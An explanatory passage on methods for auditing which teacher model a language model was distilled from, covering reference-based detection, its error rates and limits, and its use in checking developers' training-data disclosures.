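Researchers have tried to identify a model's teacher without the developer's help. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) found that shared words and phrases were an unreliable guide. But students tended to copy their teachers' grammatical patterns, meaning the order in which they use nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. The method chooses from a fixed list of candidates, so it can't identify a teacher the auditor hasn't listed.

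A more accurate method compares the student with an earlier version of itself. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, have each candidate teacher answer the same questions, then measure how well both versions of the student predict each answer:

score = (earlier version's average error per token) − (student's average error per token)

The candidate with the highest average score is the most likely teacher. Suppose the earlier version has an error of 1.10 on candidate A's answers and the student has 0.80, while on candidate B's answers the errors are 0.65 and 0.60. Training reduced the error on A's answers by 0.30 and on B's by only 0.05, so A is the better guess. The student's error is lower on B's answers only because B writes predictable text.

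Rawat and colleagues tested this on 19 students they had trained on mathematics and reasoning problems. The method picked the right teacher from four candidates every time. It also picked the right teacher from ten candidates for all seven public models known to have learned from DeepSeek R1. Earlier methods that looked only at the finished student were far less consistent. In one test, a student's teacher was already identifiable after 32 training examples.

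These results assume that the teacher is on the list. An auditor usually has to decide whether any of the listed models taught the student. To do this, Rawat and colleagues look at the gap between the two highest scores and name the top candidate as the teacher only if the gap is large enough. They tested each of the 19 students with two sets of questions, and ran each set both with the real teacher on the list and without it. This gives 76 decisions, and guessing would get half of them right.

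| How Rawat and colleagues set the threshold | Correct decisions about the gap |
|---|---|
| On other students of the same teachers | 63 of 76 (82.9%) |
| On students of other teachers | 46 of 76 (60.5%) |

The second row is closer to the situation of an auditor facing an unfamiliar teacher. Before making a final identification, the method also required a statistical test and the same answer from both sets of questions. Even so, when the threshold came from other teachers and the real teacher was missing from the list, the method identified the wrong model in 5 of 19 cases. With the real teacher on the list, it identified that teacher in 13 of 19. It did so for every student of the two reasoning models but for only one of the seven students of Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't write out its reasoning before it answers.

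With those error rates, an auditor could name more wrong teachers than right ones. Suppose an auditor checks 100 students that each have one undeclared teacher, and the list includes the right model for only 10 of them. The auditor would name the right teacher for about 7 students and a wrong one for about 24. The rates come from only three teachers and 19 students, so the real figures could be much better or worse.

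The method is especially weak when the teacher is a closed model. When Rawat and colleagues hid DeepSeek R1's reasoning and used only its final answers, the method failed to identify R1 as the teacher of any of the seven public models. Many commercial developers show users only a summary of a model's reasoning, or none of it. The American models that Chinese companies allegedly copied may therefore be among the hardest teachers to identify this way, at least for anyone but their developers.

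The method also requires the student's token probabilities and a suitable earlier version of the student. For students taught by gpt-oss-120b, comparing an instruction-trained Llama student with a base model instead of an earlier instruction-trained one cut the success rate from 100% to zero. Special instructions to the teacher can also hide its identity. When Rawat and colleagues had Llama answer under an unusual prompt format, the method identified Llama as the teacher for only two of four students. Adding examples of the student's own writing to the candidates' prompts raised the number to three.

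Rawat and colleagues also looked for a mark left by two teachers, OpenAI's o1 and o3, which use unusual typographic characters more often than other models. Students trained on their answers copy this. The researchers measured how much a student's score fell when they replaced those characters with plain codes. The drop was 0.057 to 0.073 for four students trained on o1's answers, and at most 0.037 for models that probably had no such training. The gap between the two groups is narrow, and Rawat and colleagues treat the mark as a clue that isn't enough on its own.

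Rawat and colleagues then applied both methods to models whose teachers are in dispute. DeepSeek R1 ranked as the most likely teacher of QwQ-32B, and o1 and an early version of QwQ ranked near the top for R1. If both findings are right, R1 and QwQ-32B, which generated much of Olmo 3's SFT data, are related, and traits of OpenAI's models may have reached Olmo through them. Rawat and colleagues call this a preliminary exploration, and for R1 they had to use a much older and smaller DeepSeek model as the earlier version. One of them works at OpenAI, which has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, so a replication by researchers with no connection to either company would be welcome.

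Comparing the weights of two open models can often reveal that they share a base, because fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly. A shared base matters for hidden signals, but it doesn't reveal who wrote the training text. Rawat and colleagues cite work on detecting distillation in open-weight models, but that work concerns image models.

### Whether these methods can verify a disclosure

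These methods can sometimes support one entry. If a developer declares that DeepSeek R1 wrote its SFT answers and a method ranks R1 first among ten candidates by a wide margin, the entry is probably true. Failing to find R1 would be weaker evidence against the entry, since an unusual prompt or a poor choice of earlier version can hide a real teacher.

A claim that a model had no outside teacher is much harder to check. The real teacher may be missing from the auditor's list, or may show too little of its reasoning. Candidates can also resemble one another because one taught another, and Rawat and colleagues, citing Adhikesaven, Sun and Min's *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026), warn that these dependencies often form complicated chains. The method might then name a teacher's teacher, which the developer could truthfully deny having used.

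The method cannot confirm most of Heron 2's entry. Rawat and colleagues designed their tests for a single teacher that writes the answers for the final stage of SFT, whereas Heron 2 had two teachers and then went through reinforcement learning. They also don't know which model the method would identify if one teacher wrote the answers and another rewrote them. The method doesn't show what share of the data a teacher wrote, what the teacher's system prompt was, or which models filtered and judged the answers.

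A match is therefore best used as a reason to ask for records. The company that owns the suspected teacher may have logs of the accounts that queried it and the answers it sent, and the student's developer has the training data. An inspector with access to both could search the training data for those answers and for the output of the teachers that the developer did declare. The inspector would need both because the teacher's logs don't show what the student trained on, and a dishonest developer could hand over an edited dataset. A hash of the training data, recorded before the dispute began, would make such editing easier to detect.
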